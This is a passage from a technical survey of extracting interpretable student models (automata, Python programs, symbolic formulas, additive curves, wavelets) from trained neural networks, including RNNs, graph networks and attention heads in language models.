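An RNN works like an automaton, except that its hidden states are vectors of continuous numbers. In the early 1990s, Giles and colleagues extracted automata by clustering these vectors and treating each cluster as one state of the automaton. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), this worked very well for RNNs trained on artificial regular languages (sets of strings that a deterministic finite automaton can recognise). Casey proved in 1996 that an RNN which robustly learns a regular language must organise its hidden states to correspond to the automaton for that language.

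van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, observed this happening during training. They trained an RNN with 100 hidden units on the parity of all bit strings up to length 10 and repeatedly extracted an automaton, treating two strings as the same state if they led to the same hidden vector. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate branch for every training string. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge until only a finite number remained, and the network became accurate on much longer strings, which the researchers tested up to length 10,000. Their explanation is that if two strings require the same outputs whatever follows, moving their hidden vectors together can be the fastest way to reduce the error.

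Merging requires enough training data and small initial weights. Without them, the network memorises its training strings and does no better than chance on strings of length 100, so there is no small automaton to find. Even after merging, the network had far more than two states. A standard minimisation algorithm reduced them to the two-state parity automaton, which gives the same outputs but leaves out distinctions that the network still makes.

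When a network's states don't merge exactly, it is hard to decide which vectors to group together. Omlin and Giles proposed in 1996 to divide the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals. With two intervals per unit, a network with 50 units has 2⁵⁰ possible cells, or about 10¹⁵. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this on networks with 50 or more hidden units. After 1,000 seconds the extraction was still incomplete, often with more than 60,000 states. Their own method builds an automaton from the network's outputs and uses the hidden states only to look for mistakes in the automaton.

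### Learning an automaton from queries

The method relies on L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an unknown DFA from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a given string is accepted, meaning that the output after its last symbol is 1. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton classifies every string correctly and returns a counterexample if it doesn't.

L* keeps a table whose rows are strings that lead to states and whose columns are endings that help to tell states apart. Each entry records whether the network accepts the row's string followed by the column's ending. The algorithm works as follows:

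1. Fill in the entries for every row, and for every row extended by one symbol.
2. If an extended string has a pattern of entries that matches no row, make it a new row and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, build an automaton with one state per row and submit it as an equivalence query.
4. If a counterexample comes back, add one of its endings as a new column and return to step 1.

Suppose the network has learned parity. L* starts with the empty string as its only row and the empty ending as its only column:

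| String | Network's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | The state "even" |
| 0 | 0 | Same as the empty string |
| 1 | 1 | Matches no row, so it becomes the state "odd" |
| 10 | 1 | Same as 1 |
| 11 | 0 | Same as the empty string |

Five runs of the network are enough to propose the correct automaton. If the network matches a DFA with n states, L* needs at most n equivalence queries, because each counterexample reveals at least one new state.

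Running the network answers a membership query, but no finite number of runs can answer an equivalence query in general. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by dividing the space of hidden states into cells. Each cell becomes a state of a second automaton, whose transitions are computed from one hidden vector per cell. If the two automata classify a string differently, running the network on that string shows which one is wrong.

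In the parity example, all hidden states start in one cell. The empty string and the string 1 therefore share a cell, although the proposed automaton puts them in different states. The network rejects the first and accepts the second, so the proposed automaton is right and the cell is too large. A classifier then splits the cell around the hidden vector for 1, and the comparison restarts. If the hidden vectors for 0 and 11 now fall in the first cell and the one for 10 in the second, the two automata agree and the search ends. (In practice, the first split creates up to about 1,000 cells, because the search might otherwise accept an automaton that is too small.)

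Every counterexample found this way is genuine, because it comes from a run of the network. But the two automata can agree and still both differ from the network, since each cell's transitions depend on one sampled vector. In one of 54 extractions from networks trained on random regular languages, the search accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. In 36 of the 54, the automaton it extracted recognized exactly the language the network was trained on.

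The method also helps to find errors in networks that look perfect. Weiss and colleagues trained an RNN to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But they could not extract a useful automaton from this network. After 178 seconds, L* proposed one with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. L* adds states to reproduce every quirk of a network, as if each were part of the rule. *DeepDFA* (2024) reports a milder case. When the training data contained errors, L* extraction overestimated the number of states for two of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages.

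### What random tests guarantee

An equivalence query can also be replaced by random testing, which gives a guarantee that the search through cells lacks. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, showed how many tests this takes. Choose a distribution D over strings, an error ε and a failure probability δ. For the i-th equivalence query, draw

qᵢ = (1/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2), rounded up,

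random strings from D and compare the proposed automaton with the network on each. Any disagreement serves as a counterexample. If there is none, accept the automaton.

To see why this works, suppose the i-th automaton disagrees with the network on more than a fraction ε of strings. The chance that it passes all its tests is at most

(1 − ε)^qᵢ ≤ e^(−ε·qᵢ) ≤ δ/2ⁱ.

Over all rounds, the chance of accepting a bad automaton by luck is at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first query needs 369 strings and the tenth needs 993. Later queries need more because each round adds another chance of accepting a bad automaton.

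This is PAC-distillation with automata as the target class, and it needs no assumption about how the network represents anything. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) points out that the guarantee is weaker than the exact match L* achieves with true equivalence queries. The guarantee also applies only if the process stops. If no finite automaton matches the network, the process can keep finding counterexamples forever, and an automaton taken when time runs out has not passed the test.

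The choice of D matters more for strings than for fixed-size inputs, because no distribution gives equal weight to all lengths. Suppose D adds random symbols one at a time, with a 10% chance of stopping before each. Fewer than 1% of strings have 44 or more symbols, since 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097. An automaton could be wrong about all of them and still meet the requirement for ε = 0.01. Testing every string up to some length isn't practical either. If the network behaved like a 100-state automaton, comparing it with a two-state student could require strings of up to 100 bits, of which there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰.

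Random tests can miss rare strings of any length. The email task uses 38 characters, so a uniformly random string of four or more characters ends in ".com" about once in two million times. If a network had learned the task correctly, an automaton that rejected everything would almost certainly agree with it on a test of such strings. Weiss and colleagues got this automaton when they clustered the hidden states of their email network with a standard method.

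The experiment with balanced parentheses shows how much a directed search can help. No finite automaton can recognise this language, because the nesting can be arbitrarily deep and a DFA can count only up to a fixed limit. Each automaton that L* produced was right up to some depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one. For one network, searching the cells reached depth 8 in 400 seconds, and the resulting automaton agreed with the network on 99.98% of its training strings. Random sampling reached depth 2, and its automaton agreed on 87.12%. The directed search also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, which random sampling missed. One could use both methods, searching the cells for counterexamples and then drawing random strings for the guarantee.

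### Nested languages and continuous inputs

Languages with brackets require a student that can handle nesting. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) extracts grammars in which each symbol opens a bracket, closes one or does neither. It represents a string as a tree in which each opening bracket has two branches, one for what it encloses and one for the matching closing bracket and everything after it. An extension of L* then learns an automaton that reads these trees.

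An earlier method searched an RNN's hidden states for counterexamples. da Silva and Yovine instead use Angluin's test with random trees, so their method needs only yes-or-no answers from the source network and also works on transformers, the networks behind most language models. Their guarantee applies to a distribution over trees, and several malformed trees can represent the same string.

The earlier method also assumed, without checking, that the source rejects every string with mismatched brackets. da Silva and Yovine run the source on these strings too. For a transformer trained on balanced brackets, the earlier method gave an automaton with two states, while theirs gave up to 53. The extra states describe how the transformer treats mismatched strings. They disappear when the automaton is converted into a grammar, because the grammar can describe only well-matched strings. Someone who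 reads only the grammar would miss the mistakes the transformer makes on mismatched strings.

Other work changes what the automaton reads or produces. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extract automata that can read an infinite range of symbols, such as vectors of decimal numbers. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* clusters hidden states to build machines that turn one string into another. It splits a state when the same symbol leads from it to different clusters.

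### From hidden states to Python

An automaton needs a separate state for everything it has to remember, so even adding up the numbers so far would take a state for every possible total. A program can store the total in one variable. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that finds such variables in an RNN's hidden states and writes the network's rule in Python.

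MIPS trains its own source network. For each task, it searches for a small RNN that gets every answer right on at least one batch of 65,536 test sequences. It then simplifies the weights. For any invertible matrix M, one can replace the hidden state h with M·h and adjust the weights around it so that all the outputs stay the same. MIPS uses this freedom in five steps:

1. **Whitening** rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, which makes the next step numerically stable.
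2. **Jordan normal form** chooses coordinates in which each part of the hidden state depends on as few other parts as possible.
3. **Toeplitz transformation** uses the remaining freedom to simplify the weights that read the input.
4. **De-biasing** removes constants that affect only the output and adjusts the output function to compensate.
5. **Quantization** rounds every weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

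One task is to add the last five numbers in a list. With these steps, the extracted program keeps the five most recent numbers in five variables, shifts them along as each new number arrives, and adds them up. Without the steps, the program is still correct but harder to understand, because its variables start at values such as 198 and 483 and each update mixes several of them.

Next, MIPS converts the hidden states into whole numbers or bits. For whole numbers it uses what Michaud and colleagues call an integer autoencoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this is not a neural network but a procedure that looks for a matrix A, an offset b and a vector of whole numbers k for each hidden state such that

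h ≈ A·k + b.

Suppose the hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbouring values are 1.5, 3 and 1.5, with a greatest common divisor of 1.5. The values are therefore 1.5 × k + 0.2 with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. With more dimensions, the procedure applies this idea to the areas or volumes that the gaps span. Because real hidden states are noisy, the procedure treats small remainders as zero, tries many cut-offs for "small", and keeps the result with the shortest description.

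A memory of b bits appears as 2ᵇ clusters. MIPS tries every way of assigning bit strings to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for two bits and 40,320 for three, but about 2 × 10¹³ for four, so this works only for very small memories.

The network's rule is now a table that gives the next whole numbers or bits for each combination of current values and input. The last step is symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces the table. For bits, MIPS writes the table as a combination of AND, OR and NOT, which is always possible. If the order of the bits doesn't matter, it also tries a formula based on their sum and keeps the shorter result. For whole numbers, it first tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients, then searches formulas of up to six symbols.

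### Adding two binary numbers

In one of the tasks, the network reads two binary numbers, one pair of digits at a time from the right, and outputs the digits of their sum. The trained network has two hidden dimensions, and its hidden states form four tight clusters. MIPS interprets these as two bits, which turn out to be the latest output digit and the carry. With four clusters and four possible pairs of input digits, the table has 16 rows. The previous output digit makes no difference, however, and only the sum of the carry and the two new digits matters:

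| Old carry + two input digits | Output digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The output digit is the exclusive or of the three bits (written ^ in Python), and the new carry is 1 if their sum exceeds 1. Slightly tidied and with new variable names, the program is:

```python
def add(first, second):
    carry, total = 0, []
    for p, q in zip(first, second):
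        total.append(carry ^ p ^ q)
        carry = int(carry + p + q > 1)
    return total
```

This is the method children learn for adding on paper, but in base two. Michaud and colleagues translated the program by hand into Dafny, a language for checking proofs about programs, and proved that it adds correctly. They describe the proof as covering any binary numbers, but the code in their paper covers only ten-digit numbers.

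The proof covers only the student program. MIPS extracts the program's variables from the network's hidden state, so the program is better evidence of how the network works than an automaton that L* builds from the network's outputs alone. But the program's formulas only summarise each step, and the network may compute the same update differently. Rounding can also hide differences on long sequences. If a weight of 1.0005 multiplies the hidden state at every step, the state grows by 1% after 20 steps but by a factor of 2.7 after 2,000. If MIPS rounds that weight to 1, the program can be correct on sequences of any length while the network increasingly diverges from it.

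### Results on 62 tasks

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that turn one or two lists of 10 or 20 numbers into a new list. They left out tasks that their RNNs couldn't learn perfectly. A task counted as solved if the program was right on every test, so program and network agreed on those inputs. They gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024. MIPS solved 32 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, including 11 that MIPS didn't. Neither solved the remaining 19.

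Sorting the tasks by the kind of formula that MIPS would need shows where it works:

| Formula needed | Tasks | Solved by MIPS | Solved by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| Boolean | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Other whole-number formula | 27 | 5 | 9 |
| Outside the method's scope | 2 | 0 | 2 |

MIPS is reliable when the network's rule is linear, but it solved fewer than one in five of the tasks that needed a search for other whole-number formulas.

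The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is a poor guide to today's language models, which are far better at programming. It was also uneven, because GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts at each task, with lists of only ten numbers as examples, while each RNN trained for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 sequences. Michaud and colleagues say their benchmark can't show that MIPS is better than a language model, only that MIPS can solve some tasks that a language model can't. In any case, a program that a language model writes from examples provides no evidence about how a particular network works.

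A program that solves its task can still be hard to read. In the appendix's list of programs that MIPS generated, the one that sums the last five numbers is tangled. The one for the last seven has seven variables, and their updates include constants such as 480 and −99.

Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. The first is noise. For the task |current number| − |previous number|, the hidden states lie close to a grid of whole numbers, but MIPS assigns a few of them to the wrong point. The resulting table has a few wrong entries, and the search finds no formula because it accepts only exact fits. A person could guess the rule from the same table. The second cause is that some networks store continuous quantities instead of whole numbers, as in the tasks that ask for the most frequent number so far. MIPS cannot turn these quantities into variables.

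A short program can also correspond to a complicated network. MIPS found the program for running totals modulo 3 (the remainder after division by 3) in a network with one hidden dimension. The Python program for totals modulo 8 differs by only one digit, but the smallest successful network the search found had 67 hidden dimensions, and MIPS failed to find the program.

Michaud and colleagues suggest adding decimal variables and extending the method to larger networks and transformers. State-space models may be a more natural next step, because they are modern recurrent networks whose hidden states change linearly, and MIPS's simplification steps work best on linear changes. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026) works in the opposite direction, using automata learning to give such models a better starting point.

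## Networks on continuous data turned into formulas, additive models and wavelets

MIPS fails when a network stores continuous quantities, and most quantities in the sciences are continuous. A student that predicts a force or a density will almost never match its source exactly, so fidelity is measured by the average size of the error, and any guarantee has to bound that error instead of how often the two disagree.

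A formula is the natural student model for a physicist. Symbolic regression searches for one by building expressions from variables, constants and operations such as + and ×. Programs like Eureqa and PySR use a kind of evolution, in which they keep a population of formulas, copy the better ones with random changes, swap pieces between them, and tune their constants. They record the best formula found at each level of complexity. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method works only when there are few of them. A system of eight particles in a plane, each with a position, a velocity, a charge and a mass, already has 48 inputs.

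### Fitting the parts separately

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, get around this limit by choosing a source network with small internal parts. Their graph network predicts the acceleration of each particle i in two steps:

message from particle j to particle i: mᵢⱼ = E(vᵢ, vⱼ)

acceleration of particle i: aᵢ = N(vᵢ, sum of mᵢⱼ over all j)

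Here vᵢ lists the properties of particle i, and E and N are ordinary neural networks. The design resembles Newton's mechanics, in which the forces on a particle from all the others add up to determine its acceleration. But the training data contain only accelerations, so E can learn any messages that help predict them.

After training, Cranmer and colleagues run the network on sample data, record the inputs and outputs of E and N, and fit a formula to each part. Fitting the parts separately makes the search much smaller. Suppose there are a billion candidate formulas for E and a billion for N. Without the network, only the final accelerations are known, so the right formula for E looks wrong whenever it is paired with a wrong formula for N, and the search has to cover all 10¹⁸ pairs. With the recorded messages, each formula can be tested on its own, and the search covers only 2 × 10⁹ formulas.

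Cranmer and colleagues also ran Eureqa directly on simulations of six particles, without a network. Its formula for the acceleration of particle 2 contained coordinates of particles 1, 4 and 6 but none of particle 2, and it fitted the data poorly.

### What the messages contain

The messages had 100 components, but a force in a plane has only two. Cranmer and colleagues compared four ways of training the network. The standard network could use all 100 components without a penalty. The bottleneck network had only as many components as the space has dimensions. The L₁ network had 100 components and a sparsity penalty like the one in a sparse autoencoder. The KL network instead had a penalty that pulled each component towards pure noise. The researchers then took the two most informative components (three in three dimensions) and tested how well a linear combination of the true force components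 reproduced each one. The table gives R² for the simulations in two dimensions.

| Force | Standard | Bottleneck | L₁ | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Attraction falling as 1/r | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| Attraction falling as 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| **Force laws recovered, out of 8 (in two and three dimensions)** | 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

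Prediction errors would not have revealed these differences. On the springs, the standard, bottleneck and L₁ networks had similar errors (0.047, 0.046 and 0.045), but the standard network's messages had almost no linear relation to the force.

A short argument explains why compact messages become forces. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and ignore mass. If one neighbour exerts the force f₁ and sends the message m₁, then N(m₁) = f₁. Likewise N(m₂) = f₂ for another neighbour. When both are present, the forces add up and so do the messages, so

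N(m₁ + m₂) = f₁ + f₂ = N(m₁) + N(m₂).

A continuous function with this property is linear, so N multiplies the message by some matrix A. If the message has as many components as the force and A is invertible, then m = A⁻¹f. The messages equal the forces only up to a linear transformation. E can mix the x and y components of the force in any proportions, because N can undo the mixing.

With 100 components, A is no longer invertible, so E can add to the message any vector that A maps to zero. The force is still a linear function of the message, as the linear representation hypothesis requires, but a single component of the message need not be a function of the force. A linear probe could then recover the force from the message even if symbolic regression finds no simple formula for a single component.

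The argument leaves the messages undetermined in two more ways. A may depend on the properties of the receiving particle, so the messages can be accelerations instead of forces. If the number of particles never changes, E can also add a constant to every message and N can subtract the sum of those constants.

In the spring simulation, each pair of particles pulls together or pushes apart in proportion to r − 1, where r is their distance. With Δx and Δy for the differences in position, the two components of the force are proportional to Δx(1 − 1/r) and Δy(1 − 1/r). Symbolic regression on the strongest message component of the L₁ network gave

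1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025,

which is almost exactly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). This is 0.60 times the first force component plus 1.36 times the second, with a small constant left over.

### Choosing one formula from the list

Symbolic regression returns a list of formulas, and longer ones nearly always fit better. Cranmer and colleagues choose the formula with the largest fall in the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity. Part of the list for the 1/r force, from the bottleneck network, shows how this works (m₂ is the mass of the particle that sends the message):

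| Complexity | Formula | Mean error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −34.8Δx/r² | 31.17 | 0.39 |
| 10 | −15.6m₂Δx/r² | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | (Δy − 15.6m₂Δx)/r² | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 18 | (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The rule picks the formula with complexity 16, which has the correct form. The true force also contains m₁, the mass of the receiving particle, but dividing the force by m₁ to get the acceleration cancels it. This network's messages therefore carry accelerations.

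The rule is less reliable for the 1/r² force. The formula with the best score, 0.44, is −142m₂Δy/r³, which leaves out Δx. A formula with both directions scores 0.42, even though its error is lower, at 18.4 compared with 160.3. Someone looking for an unknown law should therefore read the whole list of formulas.

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) repeated the experiment on four forces with a new training method in *SymTorch*, a software package for fitting formulas to parts of neural networks. During training, the method deletes the message components that vary least. Symbolic regression then found the correct form for all eight message components, as it did with the bottleneck, though a few formulas contained small stray constants. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer say the method doesn't require knowing the number of dimensions in advance, but they also describe pruning until the messages have that many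 components.

### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known exact formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and a simulation of the universe contained 215,854 of them. The task was to predict how much denser than average the matter is at a halo, given the halo's properties and those of its neighbours. After training with the L₁ penalty, only one of the 100 message components still varied noticeably, so each neighbour contributed a single number. Fitting both parts of the network gave

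eᵢ = sum over neighbours j of (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆·rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

excess density of halo i = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃·Mᵢ),

where M is mass, rᵢⱼ is distance and the Cs are constants. The formula's mean error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand, which adds up the mass within a fixed radius.

With the fitted constants, the first line of the new formula is close to the hand-designed sum, but with a slightly soft edge. The exponent C₇ is 20.3, so a neighbour's contribution hardly changes with distance up to a certain radius and then drops sharply. Ten percent inside the radius where the contribution has halved, it is still about 89% of its maximum, and ten percent outside that radius it is 13%. The second line differs more, because a heavier central halo lowers the estimate there but raises it in the hand-designed formula.

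To test the formula on unfamiliar conditions, Cranmer and colleagues removed the densest fifth of the halos, trained a new network on the rest, and extracted a formula from it. The new formula had the same form as the original.

| | Mean error on the halos used for training | Mean error on the denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula is less accurate than the network on halos like those in the training data, but much more accurate on denser ones. This result comes from one split of one simulation, but it supports the idea that a short formula can generalise better than the network it came from. The formula is also a poor guide to the network's behaviour on dense halos, since the two must often disagree there. Cranmer and colleagues fitted the final constants to the data, not to the network, which makes sense for finding a law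 but not for explaining a network.

### Sums of one-variable curves

Where the inputs already have meanings, as in medical or financial tables, a student can use them directly. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fit a student of the form

h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_p(x_p)

to a network's outputs, without using its activations. Each h is a curve that a reader can plot. The curves can expose unexpected behaviour. In a network that scored credit risk, the curve for the number of months since a customer last opened an account rose where it should have fallen. Tan, Caruana and colleagues then varied this input in the network itself, and the predictions rose for 70% of customers.

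An additive student cannot represent interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose a network computes x₁x₂, with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. For any value of x₁, the network's output averages to zero over x₂, so the best curve for x₁ is flat, and so is the curve for x₂. The student therefore predicts zero everywhere, even though the network's rule is simple.

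Tan, Caruana and colleagues tested this on artificial data. When the true function was a sum of one-variable terms, the student's root-mean-square difference from the network was 0.07 to 0.08. It was 0.35 after they added x₁x₂ and two other interactions. The product x₁x₂ alone accounts for 0.33. The curve for x₂ did not visibly change, so only the fidelity score shows that the student fits the network poorly.

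The same problem appears in real data on bicycle rentals. Demand peaks at commuting times on working days and around midday on other days, so a single curve for the time of day blends the two patterns. The student's error in predicting the true number of rentals was 0.98, compared with 0.38 for the network. Adding a surface for each pair of inputs reduced it to 0.60, but 12 inputs produce 66 surfaces, which is a lot to read.

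### Wavelets shaped by a network

A single point in a signal, like a single pixel in an image, means little on its own. A wavelet transform places copies of a short wave-like pattern, the wavelet, along the signal, stretched to several widths, and records how strongly each copy matches. The recorded values, called wavelet coefficients, can serve as features if the wavelet suits the task.

Ha, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations*, use a trained network f to choose the pattern. They minimise

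reconstruction error + wavelet penalty + γ·(sum of |attributions|).

The reconstruction error ensures that the coefficients preserve the signal. The wavelet penalty makes the pattern meet the mathematical conditions for a wavelet and favours representations with only a few large coefficients. An attribution measures how much the network's output changes when one coefficient changes slightly. To compute it, one rebuilds the signal from its coefficients, feeds it to f and takes the gradient of the output with respect to that coefficient. Penalising attributions favours a pattern for which the output depends on only a few coefficients.

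In a simulation where the response depended on a known wavelet, the method recovered that wavelet almost exactly from two of three starting points and approached it from the third. But Ha and colleagues set the penalty strengths by how close the result came to the known wavelet, which is impossible with real data.

They then applied the method to two scientific problems. In cell biology, a recurrent network used the brightness of one protein over time to predict whether a cell would succeed in taking in material from outside. The student, a linear model on 30 wavelet coefficients, had an R² about 10% higher than the network's 0.237 and ran over 200 times faster. The learned pattern responds to a large build-up of the protein followed by a sharp drop, which matches what biologists know about the process. In cosmology, the task was to estimate the density of matter in the universe from simulated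 maps of mass. A simple peak-counting method with the learned wavelet as its filter had an error of 0.0103, compared with 0.0116 for the network and 0.0126 for the best standard filter.

In both cases the network influences only the shape of the wavelet, and the final model learns from the true answers. Ha and colleagues compare their students with fixed wavelets and filters, which doesn't separate the network's contribution from the benefit of letting the wavelet adapt to the signals.

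### Chaotic systems and planetary orbits

A formula is short only in suitable coordinates. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer show this with the Lorenz system, a standard three-variable example of chaos. They mixed the variables into ten observed channels and trained a network that compresses these to three numbers, predicts their rates of change with a small inner network, and expands the result again. Then they replaced the inner network with formulas. On the trajectory used for training, the formulas' mean squared error was about twice the network's (15.7 and 8.2, both far below the variance of about 8,600). Averaged over 200 new trajectories, the formulas did substantially better than the network, as in the dark-matter case.

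The formulas are hard to read, however. The true equations have seven short terms in total, while each extracted equation is a complicated combination of products with six to eight constants. The network's three coordinates are an arbitrary mixture of the true ones, and the Lorenz equations, unlike a force law, change form under such mixing.

Fitting rates of change can also select the wrong formula. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports that the formula that best fit the rates of change, at complexity 30, predicted whole trajectories less accurately than one at complexity 23. Two other papers change the network instead of the search. *Teaching the Teacher* (2025) controls how smooth the source network is, so that a formula can fit it more easily. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) builds networks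 from symbolic parts and proves that they recover the true physical law in the limit of complete measurements, if the measurements determine the law uniquely.

All of these successes depend on a network whose structure suits the problem. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a 109-million-parameter transformer without such structure. It learned to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet and ran symbolic regression on its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². Across five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different nonsensical laws, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)). With a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search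 returned Newton's law every time.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer. A planet's path barely depends on its own mass, so the positions contain almost no information about m₁, which the comparison model received directly. But this doesn't explain why three of the five laws leave out the distance. The result is good evidence that the transformer didn't apply Newton's law of gravitation to the new task. It is weaker evidence about the original network's internal steps, because the formulas describe outputs after further training, and one can predict an orbit from its shape without computing any force. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work that did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbits, using a graph network with his laws of motion built in.

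### Formulas for parts of language models

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer also tried symbolic regression on two small language models from 2024. They gave Llama-3.2-1B arithmetic problems and fitted formulas to its answers. For the product of two three-digit numbers, the selected formula was

x₁·(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin x₀)).

They interpret the extra term as a systematic error in the model's arithmetic. It is tiny for most values of x₀ and large only where 31.3·sin x₀ is close to 1.66, so it may just fit a few isolated mistakes. Nothing suggests the model computes a sine. The correct formula was also on the list for addition, multiplication and converting temperatures, but not for counting the 1s in a string.

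The other experiment replaced MLP blocks in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each of the model's 28 layers has one of these blocks, which transforms the activations at each position in the text. The researchers compressed a block's input to 32 numbers and its output to 8, then fitted a formula to each of the 8. They started with the blocks that mattered least. Replacing one block made the model 2.4% faster and raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 0.44. Replacing four made it 9.8% faster and raised perplexity by up to 3 points. Most of the increase in perplexity came from the compression rather than the formulas.

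This saves computation but explains little, because the 32 inputs to each formula are mixtures of activations that have no names. *Weights to Code* (2026) avoids the problem with a transformer designed so that each MLP module takes only a few separate inputs. PySR can then recover exact rules such as 2u₁ + u₂, which become lines in a program.

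## Attention heads in language models replaced by programs

Replacing a few blocks of a language model does not show what could replace the whole model. Boix-Adserà thinks small decision trees and circuits are almost certainly too limited, because language models memorise so much. A million unrelated yes-or-no facts take about a million bits to store, so a tree or circuit that reproduces them all needs a description about that long, which nobody could read.

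Boix-Adserà therefore suggests other target classes, some of which keep the facts apart from the procedure that uses them:

- a large memory plus a circuit with limited access to it, in which gates correspond to concepts and only a few are active for any sentence
- a large memory plus a small program, for example in RASP, a language whose operations mirror attention
- a large logic circuit in which many gates correspond to concepts people understand, such as words from a dictionary
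- a student for the upper layers only, which may do the higher-level reasoning, with the lower layers left as they are.

Such students might make errors in reasoning easier to find, but Boix-Adserà gives no algorithm for producing such models. Existing work only replaces single parts of a language model or translates whole transformers trained on one small task.

### What an attention head computes

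A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each one. Attention heads are the parts that move information between tokens. A head turns the vector of each token i into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and then computes

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / (sum of exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d) over all tokens l)

output for token i = sum of Aᵢⱼ·vⱼ over all tokens j,

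where d is the length of the key vectors. Aᵢⱼ is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j, so each row of the matrix A adds up to 1. In models that generate text, such as GPT-2 and Llama, the sums cover only token i and the tokens before it.

Suppose a head has these weights for "The cat sat":

| | The | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **cat** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
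| **sat** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The attention head's output for "sat" is 0.6 times the value of "The", plus 0.3 times the value of "cat", plus 0.1 times the value of "sat". These weights come from the attention matrix and determine how much of each word's information, contained in its value, goes into the output.

### Programs written by a language model

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replace the matrix A with a Python program that computes the weights from the text alone. Their method has four steps:

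1. Run the model on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, and record every head's attention matrices.
2. For each head, list the largest 2.5% of the weights as pairs of tokens, and ask another language model for a Python function that reproduces the pattern on new sentences. The function may use standard software for analysing grammar.
3. Show the language model where its function worked best and worst, and ask for one revision.
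4. Score the programs on held-out text, and give each head the best-fitting program from all those written for the same model.

Hayes and colleagues mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 as the language model. They spent about $150 on 1,664 attention heads in four models: GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-3B and BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions.

Hayes, Andreas and Li, in *ViewLLM*, an earlier website for the project, give an example based on grammar. Simplified, and without the lines for special tokens, it is:

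```python
def grammar_attention(sentence):
    words = parse(sentence)
    A = np.zeros((len(words), len(words)))
    for word in words:
        for child in word.children:
            A[word.i, child.i] = 1
            A[child.i, word.i] = 1
    return A / A.sum(axis=1, keepdims=True)
```

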